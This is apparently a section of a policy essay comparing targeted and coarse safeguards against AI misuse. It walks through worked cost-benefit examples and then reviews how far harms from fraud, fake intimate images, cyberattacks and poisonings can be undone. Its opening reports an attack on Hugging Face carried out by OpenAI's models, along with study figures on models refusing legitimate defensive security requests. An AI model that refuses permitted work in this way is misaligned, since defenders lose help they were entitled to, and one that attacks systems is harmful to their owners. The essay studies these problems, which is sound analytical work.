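Blocking legitimate use can cause harm, and some of that harm may be irreversible. If a security team loses a day during a break-in, it can't take back the data that attackers copied that day. The best-documented case comes from the attack that OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. They had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because the filters did not distinguish investigators from attackers.

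The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on their own computers. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. Hugging Face did not report any lasting loss from the refusals and said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

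The case counts against coarse safeguards in two ways. The filters were meant to be targeted, but for this group of users they had the same effect as withdrawing the model. The staff recovered quickly only because someone had published the weights of a capable model, and a rule against publishing any such weights would have prevented its publication.

According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), the chipmaker Nvidia cited the incident when it launched an alliance to promote open AI tools for defenders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agreed that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But he denied that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and argued that the opposite is at least as likely where attackers have a strong advantage. The incident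 shows only what an open model did for one defender, so it can't settle whether open access helps defenders more than attackers.

Refusals of this kind were common before the attack. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall, including cases where the answer was too vague to use. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3.

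The models refused most often where help mattered most. They refused 43.8% of requests about securing a system against attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, and none of those about reading logs. Hugging Face was also analysing logs, but it pasted in the attackers' own code, and the models it tried were about two years newer. For requests about securing systems, even a filter that stopped every attacker would have a Targetedness Ratio of only 100 ÷ 43.8, or about 2.3. The ratio across all of a model's users would be much higher, because most of them never make such requests.

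Telling the models that the work was authorised made them more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. Students who mention authorisation may tend to ask about more sensitive tasks, so Campbell and colleagues removed the statement from the same requests, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. One explanation they suggest is that attackers often claim to be authorised, so the models learned to treat the claim as a trick.

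Newer models may not be more permissive. LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité* reports that recent versions of Anthropic's Opus seem more restrictive about reverse-engineering malware. It relies on the experience of a few analysts, which is much weaker evidence than a count of refusals.

### Medicine and the uses a filter blocks

Delaying medical research could do much more harm than losing an afternoon of log analysis. Researchers who develop antidotes need to know which molecules are toxic and why, and they can't get this information from a model that withholds it from everyone. Anderljung and Hazell suggest an approval process for these researchers to avoid such delays, but they cite no recorded case of delay. They also warn that restricting academics' access to leading models could make it harder for society to discover those models' limits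 and effects.

The antidote problem shows a weakness in counting uses. In the first filter example, suppose one of the 10,000 uses is research towards an antidote worth 50,000, while the rest are still worth 1 each. Without a safeguard, the net value is 59,999 − 50,000 = 9,999. If the filter blocks 100 uses, including the antidote research, the net value falls to 4,900, which is worse than having no safeguard. The filter still blocks only 1% of uses, but it blocks more than 80% of their value.

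This failure is realistic because research on antidotes looks like research on poisons, and defending a network looks like attacking one. A filter is likely to wrongly block the legitimate users closest to the danger, whose work may prevent irreversible harm. If the developer exempts the antidote researcher and the filter blocks the other 99 uses, the net value rises to 54,900, while the value of withdrawing the model is still 0.

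### Access by user

Exemptions require the developer to know who is asking. A user's claim about their identity in a request is poor evidence, since anyone can write it, but a developer can check an applicant's employer or laboratory before granting access. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes grades of access that depend on the type of user and the context. It also proposes a classifier to decide which requests need a higher grade. The classifier is based on gradient routing, a training method that confines chosen knowledge to a known part of a model. This is meant to avoid relying on a separate, less capable monitor that may miss what the model is doing.

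A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *thoughts on governing catastrophic ai misuse risk*, favours giving defenders access first. It warns that blanket or permanent restrictions could concentrate control of AI and leave society less resilient. This harm is hypothetical, but it could be hard to reverse because people without access to a technology have little chance to learn how to defend against it.

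In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner considers how long such restrictions can last. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wider spread an "adaptation buffer". During that time, society knows what misusers will soon be able to do and can prepare its defences. A developer could use the buffer to let security teams find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers have the same model. Withholding the model from everyone would keep it from attackers for just as long, but also from the people who need it to prepare.

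## The case for coarse safeguards

A filter that stops 90% of misuse still lets a tenth of it through. A bank can refund the victim of a small fraud that gets past the filter, but nobody can undo a fatal poisoning. Advocates of coarse safeguards argue that when misuse could kill, a developer should give up some or even all legitimate use to prevent the deaths that the filter would fail to stop. They can hold this view and still consider precise filters valuable.

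Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer narrower measures later in the Misuse Chain, but they accept this argument in principle. They write that when an AI system can cause severe harm, the benefits of even "fairly blunt" restrictions on its capabilities may outweigh the drawbacks. They compare such cases to nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is hard to defend against, and threatening to retaliate risks escalation, so governments try to keep the weapons themselves from spreading.

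### The toxin case

In the MegaSyn experiment, a drug-design program listed over 40,000 candidate toxins within hours. It is the best-known example of a misuse that later measures could do little about. The researchers only had to swap a 1 and a 0 in the program. They presented the result in 2021 at Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference series on science and arms control. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) report in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* that the list included the nerve agent VX.

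Anderljung and Hazell see little prospect of limiting the harm once someone has made such a chemical. An attacker could strike in a vast number of ways and places, and the harm could be severe. The police can punish a poisoner afterwards, but ideally they would intervene while the attack is still being planned. These are good reasons to act at the first stage of the chain, before anyone has the chemical.

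Even so, Anderljung and Hazell would keep drug-discovery models available through the developer's servers, with the toxicity filter and approval process described earlier. The developer could also log who generated which molecules, which might help the police prevent an attack or trace the attacker. Anderljung and Hazell expect measures outside AI to matter even more, such as requiring custom chemical manufacturers to screen orders. A researcher who orders harmless compounds would hardly notice the screening. Their proposal for the toxin case therefore combines early action with narrow restrictions.

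The experiment is also weaker evidence of danger than the number of molecules suggests. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, notes that nobody synthesised or tested any of the molecules, and concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program, not how toxic its results are. Brackmann and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the original account of the experiment, describe it as a wake-up call. But they add that chemists already know how to make the traditional nerve agents, partly from published sources, so an attacker would find those easier than a new compound.

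A safeguard on an AI model can prevent only the harm that the model adds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes common limits for AI companies, bases its misuse limits on expected harm and separates the harm that AI adds from the harm that would occur without it. Suppose a poisoner would cause 4 million units of harm with a known agent and 5 million with one designed by AI. Withdrawing the model would prevent only 1 million of the 5 million, because the poisoner could still use the known agent.

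### When residual harm outweighs use

The filter example from the case for targeted safeguards shows when withdrawal becomes the better choice. The model has 10,000 legitimate uses worth 1 each, and the filter stops 90% of misuse and blocks 1% of legitimate use. If the one misuse costs 5,000,000 instead of 50,000, the results are:

| Option | Value of use | Expected harm | Net value | Product of the two ratios |
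|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | −4,990,000 | None |
| Filter | 9,900 | 500,000 | −490,100 | 45,000 |
| Withdraw the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The filter prevents 4.5 million in expected harm and sacrifices 100 in use value, so it is far better than no safeguard. It also scores 90 times higher than withdrawal on Anderljung and Hazell's formula. But it leaves 500,000 in expected harm, about 50 times the value of the remaining use.

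The formula shows whether a safeguard is worth having, but it leaves out the harm that remains with the safeguard in place. Choosing between safeguards requires weighing that harm against the use each one preserves.

In *Advice on Guidance Peer Review of Draft Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis*, Blomquist (2025) endorses the rule that benefit-cost ratios "are not meaningful indicators of net benefits". The final *Circular A-4* (2023), from the US Office of Management and Budget, quotes a 1993 presidential order directing agencies to choose the regulatory approach with the greatest net benefits, unless a statute requires another.

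If the misuse causes harm H, the filter has a net value of 9,900 − 0.1H, and withdrawal has a net value of 0. The filter is therefore better than withdrawal only if H is below 99,000.

Repair raises the switching point. If someone can repair half of the harm with negligible effort, the filter leaves only 0.05H, and the two options are equal when H is 198,000. If a share r of the harm can be repaired, the switching point is 99,000 ÷ (1 − r). It reaches 990,000 when r is 90%, and if all the harm can be repaired, no misuse is harmful enough to justify withdrawal. Irreversibility therefore strengthens the case for a coarse safeguard, because the harm that the filter leaves can't be reduced by repair.

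This argument does not rely on giving irreversibility separate weight, so someone who counts irreversibility only as part of expected loss can accept the argument. Assessors who treat it as a separate dimension will favour withdrawal sooner. If an assessor triples the loss assigned to every irreversible harm, the switching point falls from 99,000 to 33,000.

If misusers can turn to another model, this affects the calculation in the same way as repair. Suppose a share s of the harm a safeguard stops would still occur by other means. Withdrawal then leaves sH of harm, and the filter leaves 0.1H + 0.9sH. The difference is 0.1(1 − s)H, so the switching point is 99,000 ÷ (1 − s). The MegaSyn researchers built their program from public data and software, which suggests that s could be high for skilled chemists. Anderljung and Hazell concede that some attackers could train their own models, but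 think it is still worth reducing the number of people who can cause such harm. In the example they would be right even if s were large, because when H is 5,000,000, withdrawal remains better until s exceeds about 98%.

The switching point is also sensitive to errors in estimating how much misuse the filter stops. If the filter stops only 80% of misuse rather than 90%, the switching point halves to 49,500. For a misuse whose harm is 60,000, a developer who expects the filter to stop 90% would value it at 3,900, but if it stops only 80%, its value is −2,100. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evidence of how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

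If a harm is reversible, the developer can measure the filter's performance from its failures and pay for the damage. Learning this way about irreversible harms means accepting losses that nobody can repair. The developer can test the filter with simulated attacks instead, but real attackers may try something the testers did not. This uncertainty is one of the better reasons for a coarse safeguard such as withdrawing a hosted model, which does not depend on recognising each misuse.

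### Why review and repair may not be enough

A stronger argument would show that no amount of checking and repairing can make up for failing to prevent an irreversible harm. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a result of this kind in the first chapter of a preliminary monograph. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They begin with how banks cope with losses.

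A bank holds capital, a reserve of money that absorbs losses when borrowers default. This works because the losses are also money. But if an AI agent leaks a database, no reserve can make the data secret again. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no equivalent of capital for such harms, and that the only substitute is to make the harmful action impossible.

The model has three controls. Review checks an agent's actions and blocks the harmful ones, repair reverses or limits the damage, and prevention removes the agent's ability to take certain irreversible actions. A filter that inspects each request and stops most of the dangerous ones would therefore count as review, even though it acts before the harm occurs.

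The model also divides financial harm into a recoverable part and a catastrophic part. More review or repair reduces the recoverable part towards zero. The catastrophic part is irreversible, and only prevention reduces it. If prevention makes a fraction c of the catastrophic actions impossible, the catastrophic harm is multiplied by 1 − c.

The organisation that uses the agent sets a limit on the average loss in its worst sessions, a measure called expected shortfall. Let θ be the least that a catastrophe costs, p its highest probability per session under the attacks considered, and w the share of sessions that count as the worst. Without prevention, and even with unlimited review and repair, the expected shortfall is at least

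θ × min(1, p/w).

If this exceeds the organisation's limit, no combination of review and repair is acceptable.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and occurs in about 0.59% of sessions. The worst 1% of sessions can include every catastrophe, so at least 59% of those sessions lose $50,000 or more. Using the unrounded probability, the average loss in the worst 1% is at least $29,708. This exceeds the organisation's limit of $2,500, so the organisation must use some prevention. The cheapest acceptable design in the example makes about 99% of the catastrophic actions impossible. These figures are illustrative, as Nagaraj and Lee stress, and don't estimate any real system's risk.

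The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. If review and repair have no effect on the catastrophic part, more of them obviously won't help. The proof adds a way to check, before anyone builds the system, whether the remaining harm exceeds a chosen limit.

The assumption is reasonable for an agent that can send an irrevocable payment before anyone can check it, but less so for a hosted chatbot, whose filter can block a dangerous answer before the user sees it. Published weights are closer to the agent, because the developer can no longer review what users do with them.

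Nagaraj and Lee say that the result is "not a universal law" and weakens if review can block the action with probability q. The lower bound is then multiplied by 1 − q. A review that blocked 90% of catastrophic actions would reduce it from $29,708 to about $2,970, still above the $2,500 limit. If q exceeds about 92%, the bound falls below the limit and no longer rules out a design without prevention. Such a design could still be unacceptable, because the bound is only the smallest possible loss.

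A simulation elsewhere in the chapter models a system in which review does block some catastrophes. Reviewers stop 90% of the harmful actions they examine, but they can examine only a limited number. With review alone, an irreversible catastrophe still gets through in about 6.6 of every 10,000 sessions, or about 660 times a year at a million sessions a year. Advocates of coarse safeguards can reasonably cite this as an example of residual harm, because a failure rate that looks tiny for one session becomes intolerable over many sessions.

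### Prevention can be narrow

Prevention, in Nagaraj and Lee's sense, can consist of withholding a single permission, so this result does not imply that irreversible harms call for coarse safeguards. For example, a bank could let an AI agent answer customers, correct records and issue small refunds, but give it no way to send an irrevocable transfer abroad. A separate process with its own authorisation would handle those transfers. The agent could not cause that loss, and its other work would continue as before.

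The result therefore supports acting before the harm, which is possible with either narrow or coarse measures. Removing the one permission and withdrawing the agent would both satisfy the model's limit, but nothing in the model makes withdrawal preferable.

The same approach can work for a language model if developers can separate the dangerous ability from its other abilities. One method is to remove harmful material from the training data so the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, describes emerging evidence that this may work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. The method would then suit irreversible harms well, since help with weapons is among the most dangerous things a model can provide.

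Suppose that 500 of the model's 10,000 uses are in chemistry, and the developer can remove its knowledge of chemistry. This safeguard is coarse because it blocks every chemistry use, but it leaves the other 9,500 uses intact. If it stops 99.9% of the misuse, the expected harm falls from 5,000,000 to 5,000 and the net value is 4,500, which is better than the 0 from withdrawing the whole model. If it stops only 99%, the net value is −40,500 and withdrawal is better. The restriction is better than withdrawal only if it stops more than about 99.8% of the misuse.

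Developers may struggle to reach such a figure. Training datasets are so large that it is difficult to find all the harmful material in them. Developers can also try to make a trained model unlearn something, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that current methods can be fragile and can affect other abilities. A restriction meant to remove only knowledge of poisons could leave some of it in place while making the model worse at medicine.

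### When narrow measures run out

The easiest systems to withdraw provide little support for coarse safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell cite DeepNude, an application built to remove women's clothing from photographs, as something that should preferably not exist. Withdrawing it prevents almost no legitimate use, so withdrawal is a targeted safeguard here. The choice is harder when a system is valuable and its misuse looks like legitimate use.

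A filter that cannot distinguish misuse from legitimate use blocks the same share, x, of each. If U is the total value of legitimate use, the net value is (1 − x)(U − H). The best choice is therefore to block everything when H is larger than U, and to block nothing when U is larger. If the filter in the example blocked 90% of legitimate use as well as 90% of misuse, the net value would be −499,000, slightly worse than with the original filter and far worse than with withdrawal.

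Real filters usually do better than chance, but they come close to chance on requests for some tasks, such as testing a network for weaknesses. Image filters can both miss harmful requests and block harmless ones. Anderljung and Hazell note that a filter for violent pictures could miss a request for a horse lying in "a puddle of red liquid", and a filter for sexual ones could reject a request that mentions the breast stroke.

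AI agents make the problem harder because misuse can span many steps. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that content filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, and much less well when harm emerges from a long series of actions or from several agents working together. A poisoner might split a project into twenty chemistry questions, each of which a student could also ask. A filter that judged each question separately would have to either block students' questions too or allow the poisoner's.

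Withdrawing the model from everyone is not justified just because legitimate and malicious requests look identical. The developer may still be able to tell the users apart and restrict access to approved ones. The case for a coarse safeguard is strong only if checks on users also fail, or would exclude nearly everyone with a good reason to use the model.

A coarse safeguard can also be justified when a filter distinguishes misuse well but the residual harm is too large to accept. On the simplest reading, the harm is too large when it outweighs the use the filter preserves, as it does when misuse costs more than the 99,000 switching point. A stricter reading limits the worst outcomes, as Nagaraj and Lee do. Suppose the misuse costs 90,000. The filter is then worth 900 on average, so it is slightly better than withdrawal. But it also carries a one-in-ten chance of losing 80,100, so a developer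 that refuses to risk a loss of more than 50,000 would withdraw the model anyway.

Such a limit needs its own justification, because it can mean giving up a lot of value. If the model's legitimate use were worth 20,000 instead of 10,000, the filter would be worth 10,800 on average, but the developer would have to forgo it because its worst outcome would still be a loss of 70,200. Someone who believes that no amount of ordinary use can make up for a death may accept this, but would have to explain why the same reasoning does not rule out cars.

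Coarse safeguards are much easier to defend when they are temporary. *Regulating AI Agents* suggests restricting access to some powerful models, delaying their public release and widening access only after evidence of safe use. Suppose the misuse would do 150,000 worth of harm over a year, with the risk and the legitimate use spread evenly across it. Releasing the model at once with the 90% filter is worth −5,100. If a month of testing improves the filter so that it stops 95% of misuse, the remaining eleven months are worth 2,200, which is better than either immediate release or permanent withdrawal. If testing brings no improvement, the developer can still withhold the model, and it loses only the cost of the tests compared with withdrawing the model at the start.

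## Which misuse harms can be undone

How much of a harm people can repair affects whether a coarse safeguard is justified. This differs greatly between fraud, fake intimate images, cyberattacks and poisonings, and often between cases of the same kind.

### Stolen money

A fraudulent bank transfer can be reversed while the money is in an account that a bank can freeze. In the United States, the victim asks their bank to recall the payment and files a complaint with the FBI. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the bureau's Recovery Asset Team then sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account. If the thief has already moved the money, the team can send the same request to the next bank.

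In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents in which thieves tried to take $1.164 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The rate was 61% for transfers within the United States and about 52% for transfers abroad. Frozen money does not necessarily return to the victim, so victims may have recovered a smaller share this way.

These were also unusually favourable cases. The frozen money equals only about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI's complaint centre that year. More than half of the reported losses involved cryptocurrency, where often no bank can recall a payment.

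In the earlier filter example, withdrawing the model became the better choice at a harm of 99,000. A repairable share of 58% raises that threshold to about 236,000, while a share of 3% raises it only to about 102,000. The true share for fraud is probably between the two, because the 3% leaves out money that banks recovered or refunded without the team's help.

Whether a fraud can be reversed depends largely on how quickly someone responds. In August 2025, people buying a home wired more than $449,000 to a thief who had impersonated their lawyers. When the team contacted the receiving bank, the full amount was still there. In another case, the team had a bank freeze an account that had received $1.3 million from an older buyer in Missouri. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, and the city's bank was able to recall the payment because of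 the earlier freeze.

Victims of slower frauds often don't know they need to act. The FBI also looks for people who are still paying into fake cryptocurrency investments. It warned 3,780 of them in 2025, and 78% had not realised they were victims. Trying to recover money late can add to the loss, because criminals pose as lawyers or officials who can get it back. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about these recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion.

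### Refunds that move the loss

Britain relies more heavily on refunds. Since October 2024, banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim for payments between UK accounts, and victims have 13 months to claim. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the rule, splits the cost equally between the firm that sent the money and the firm that received it. Seers, writing for Reuters, reports that no other country requires such refunds.

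Most eligible victims get their money back quickly. The Payment Systems Regulator reports that between October 2024 and March 2026, firms returned 88% of eligible losses, or £316 million, and closed 82% of claims within five business days. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, puts the reimbursement rate across all APP fraud at 65%, up from 54% before the rule. Many of the other losses involve payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or between a victim's own accounts, which the rule generally does not cover.

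Whether a victim gets a refund still depends partly on their bank. Payment Expert (2026) reports that before the rule, the regulator found a gap of 61 percentage points between the highest and lowest reimbursement rates at the 14 largest banking groups. Frontier Economics found that rates under the rule still ranged from 21% to 94%, although part of that range comes from differences in how firms record data.

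A refund moves the loss to someone else without reversing it. If a thief takes £1,000 and the victim's bank and the receiving bank each refund half, the victim loses nothing, each bank loses £500, and the thief keeps the £1,000. If the receiving bank instead freezes the money and sends it back, the victim still loses nothing, the banks lose nothing, and the thief gains nothing.

UK Finance, the banks' trade body, makes this complaint in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), noting that the stolen money "still flows to" organised crime. According to the report, victims got back £354.3 million of the £576.4 million lost to APP fraud in 2025. The amount returned combines refunds with money recovered from the thieves' accounts, so it doesn't show how much of the stolen money was recovered.

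Moving the loss to banks can still prevent later losses, because a bank that pays for fraud has more reason to stop it. Frontier Economics estimates that authorised push payment (APP) fraud through Britain's main instant-payment system was about 21% lower in the first year of the reimbursement rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The fall was largest at firms that previously had the most fraud. UK Finance disagrees that reimbursement is stopping fraud, and reports that APP losses rose 19% in 2025.

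Much of this disagreement is about when to count a scam. Frontier Economics counts it when it happens, while UK Finance counts it when a firm closes the claim, so its 2025 total includes investment scams that began before the rule. The fall is also less impressive than it looks because losses on APP payments abroad, which the rule does not cover, rose by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025, and some of that fraud may have moved there in response to the rule.

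### What remains after a refund

A refund is an adequate remedy for many fraud victims, but for others money doesn't repair all the damage. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) covered 506 people who said they had been victims since November 2024. About half (51%) agreed that a full refund would resolve the fraud for them, and 49% said they trusted other people less.

The survey is less informative about the worst cases, because 60% of the victims had lost less than £200. Someone who loses their savings may have to sell a home or go without medical treatment before any refund arrives. In 2025 the FBI made suicide-intervention referrals for 38 of the investment-fraud victims it had contacted. Fraud can therefore lead to a death even when the stolen money is recoverable.

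Some victims also miss out on an available remedy. In the survey, 39% had received nothing back. About half of those without a refund had never asked for one, most often because they didn't realise they could recover the money.

### Intimate images that come back

In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. One post drew more than 45 million views in the roughly 17 hours before X removed it. Other accounts kept posting the images, and X resorted to temporarily blocking searches for her name.

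An invented example shows why the first hours matter. Suppose the number of copies doubles every six hours, so there are 4 after 12 hours and 256 after 48. If platforms then delete 95% of them, about 13 remain, and at the same rate they grow back to 256 in about 26 hours. Removal therefore has to include a way to stop people from uploading the picture again.

The usual method is hash matching, in which a platform compares the digital fingerprint, or hash, of each new upload with those of known abusive images. StopNCII, a free service for adults, creates the hash on the victim's own device, so the picture never leaves the device. Many systems use hashes that stay similar when someone resizes or compresses the picture.

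This works only on platforms that take part, and an image generator can easily make a new picture of the same person with a different hash. Anderljung and Hazell describe a partial solution, training classifiers to recognise prohibited material that nobody has reported before. These classifiers can catch new fakes, but a picture alone doesn't show whether the person consented.

Removing an image also depends on how the platform handles reports. Qiwei and colleagues tested this in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) by posting on X 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people, then reporting half as copyright violations and half as nudity without consent. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the others within three weeks. The images were equally easy to delete, so the difference came from the reporting procedure.

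Removal rates can be high when a specialist handles the reports. The Revenge Porn Helpline, a British service, has reported that it gets about 90% of images removed. Many of the rest are on foreign sites that ignore its requests, and a victim can do little about those.

The harm to victims can outlast the pictures. McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse for *'It's Torture for the Soul'* (2021). Many described the harm as constant, because they could never be sure who had seen the images or when the images would reappear. Most of this evidence concerns real images, and interviews can't show how common such effects are. But the fear of reappearance applies to fakes too, since viewers may believe they are real.

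### Laws on removing and making the images

The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, covers intimate images published without consent, whether real or made with AI. Once a victim sends a valid request, a platform that hosts users' posts must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. Publishing such an image is also a federal crime, punishable by up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult.

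The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has been able to enforce the removal rule since 19 May 2026. It can treat a platform's failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice and seek civil penalties.

A 48-hour limit is a large improvement for someone whose reports a platform would otherwise ignore for weeks, but it is still slow compared with how fast images spread. X took 17 hours to remove the most viewed Swift post, which would have met the deadline. The duty to look for copies covers only identical ones, so a platform can comply while an edited version keeps circulating. Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also warn that platforms with little time to check requests will delete lawful material to avoid penalties.

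The EU will act at an earlier stage. From 2 December 2026, the Digital Omnibus will ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The AI Act's fines for prohibited practices go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. There is no evidence yet of how well the ban works, because regulators can't enforce it before that date. Under a separate EU directive, member states must make it a crime by June 2027 to share fake intimate images without consent, if sharing them is likely to cause the victim serious harm.

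The ban could spare many victims an irreversible harm by preventing images from being made. It will be hardest to enforce against people who already have an image generator on their own computers, and their victims will still depend on the removal law.

### Cyberattacks and the limits of a backup

Ransomware is software that scrambles an organisation's files so that an attacker can demand payment to restore them. If the organisation made a clean backup before the attack, it can restore the files without paying. The FBI recommends keeping copies offline or away from the main site, in a form that nobody can alter, because attackers look for backups and destroy them.

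The shipping company Maersk recovered from a severe cyberattack in 2017. Malware called NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data, spread through the company's network. Maersk's staff reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, and the company estimated its losses at up to $300 million.

The recovery depended partly on luck. The malware had wiped nearly every copy of the records that controlled who could log in to Maersk's network. One copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the server offline. Without that copy, rebuilding after the same attack would have taken much longer.

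Restoring a system does not erase the attackers' copies of its data. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments and prescriptions across the United States. Restoring the main services took weeks, and restoring the rest took months. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, put the cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion.

The criminals had also taken data on about 190 million people. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, partly to protect those records, but a second criminal group later claimed to have them and published samples. Criminals may promise to delete data in return for payment, but the victim has no way to check whether other copies exist.

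Waghmare and Sufi's requirements for exact restoration explain the difference between the two cases. Maersk had a surviving record of the earlier state and the ability to restore it. Change Healthcare could rebuild its systems, but outsiders had already seen the patients' records. Neither attack is known to have used AI, but the limits on repair would be the same if an AI system had written the malware.

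Disclosed data can also cause new harms long after the attack. UK Finance notes that criminals can use it for months or even years. A medical history can't be replaced, but a bank can replace a stolen card number in a few days, which makes that part of a disclosure nearly harmless.

There is no good overall rate of recovery from cyberattacks, and the figures for losses are incomplete. The FBI received more than 3,600 ransomware complaints in 2025, with reported losses of just over $32 million. The attack on Change Healthcare alone cost the company's owner about a hundred times as much in 2024. The FBI's total normally leaves out lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, and some victims don't report any loss. The total therefore omits most of what victims have to repair or can't get back, and an assessor who relied on it would conclude that ransomware does little damage.

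### Deaths, injuries and outbreaks

Deaths from a chemical or biological attack are irreversible, but doctors can treat injuries and health officials can still contain an outbreak. Trials of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work help estimate how likely such an attack is, but they do not measure how much of the harm could be undone.

The time available for treatment can be very short. Nerve agents such as sarin disable an enzyme that the body needs to control its muscles and breathing. Drugs called oximes can free the enzyme, but only until its bond with the poison becomes permanent. This takes a few hours with sarin and only minutes with soman, a related agent. After that, other drugs and a ventilator can still keep the patient alive while the body makes new enzyme.

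A single attack can cause both temporary and permanent harm. In 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending more than 5,000 to hospitals. Most patients had mild symptoms and recovered quickly, but some survivors still had eye problems or psychological trauma years later.

Anthrax allows more time because it does not normally spread from person to person, and antibiotics can prevent the disease if people take them soon after exposure. When someone posted letters containing anthrax in the United States in 2001, 22 people fell ill. Eleven of them had the inhaled form, the most dangerous, and five of those died. Officials advised about 10,000 others who might have been exposed to take antibiotics. Even the contamination was reversible, though at great expense, and a mail centre in Washington reopened after more than two years.

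With a contagious disease, delay also increases the number of victims. Suppose each case infects two others, each round of infection takes five days, and health officials introduce measures that cut this to one new infection for every two cases. If the measures start after three rounds, there will be 23 cases in total. If they start after six rounds, only 15 days later, there will be 191. With a death rate of 5%, the delay raises expected deaths from about one to nearly ten.

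Health authorities stopped the outbreak of SARS, a new natural disease, by July 2003, after about 8,100 known cases and 774 deaths. They did so mainly by finding and isolating patients, which worked because people with SARS were most infectious after they became visibly ill. Covid-19 often spread before people had symptoms, and similar measures failed to stop it worldwide. A pathogen released in an attack could spread like either one, so an assessor can't assume that an outbreak can be contained.

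### Comparing the four harms

The comparison below separates what people can repair from what remains. The rates measure different things and are not directly comparable.

| Harm | What people can restore | When repair must begin | How often it succeeds | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The money | Before the thief moves it out of reach; within 13 months for a UK refund | 58% of the money frozen in the FBI team's cases; 65% of UK APP losses refunded | A loss to the banks, distress, lost trust |
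| Fake intimate images | The victim's control over further copies, in part | Within hours | About 90% of images removed by one helpline | Viewers' memories, hidden copies, fear of reappearance |
| Cyberattacks | Systems and files with a surviving copy | Before the attack, by making backups | No reliable overall rate | Disclosed data, files without a copy |
| Chemical and biological attacks | The health of some survivors; control of an outbreak | Within minutes to days | Depends on the agent: 6 of 11 people with inhaled anthrax survived in 2001 | Deaths, lasting injuries |

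How reversible a harm is often depends on the people and institutions around the victim. A fake image may disappear within a day or stay up for weeks, depending on which reporting form the victim fills in. Governments and companies can therefore make some harms more reversible, for example by freezing stolen money faster or keeping better backups. They can do much less to reverse the disclosure of a secret, and they cannot reverse a death.

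Whether a harm can be undone also depends on how much time has passed. A stolen transfer may be reversible on Monday but not on Wednesday, after the thief has converted the money to cryptocurrency. An assessment should therefore state how soon someone is likely to notice the harm, which for an investment scam may be months after the first payment.

HARM66+ gives each category a single rank, which hides differences in reversibility within the category. It ranks financial harm as the least irreversible, but a pensioner who loses their savings to an untraceable thief may never get them back, while most of the people who went to hospital after the Tokyo attack soon recovered. The Maersk and Change Healthcare attacks would both count as digital harm, but Maersk mostly had to rebuild its computers, while Change Healthcare lost control of millions of medical records.

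Rating each part of an incident separately also leads to better decisions about safeguards. Suppose an attack on a hospital does 100 units of harm, 70 from the loss of its systems and 30 from the disclosure of patients' records. Backups repair 90% of the harm from the lost systems but none of the harm from the disclosure, so 37 units remain. Perfect backups would remove only another 7, while a safeguard that stopped attackers from copying the records would remove 30. An assessor who knew only that 63% of the harm was repairable could easily spend money on improving the backups instead of protecting the records.

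## How well targeted safeguards prevent irreversible harm

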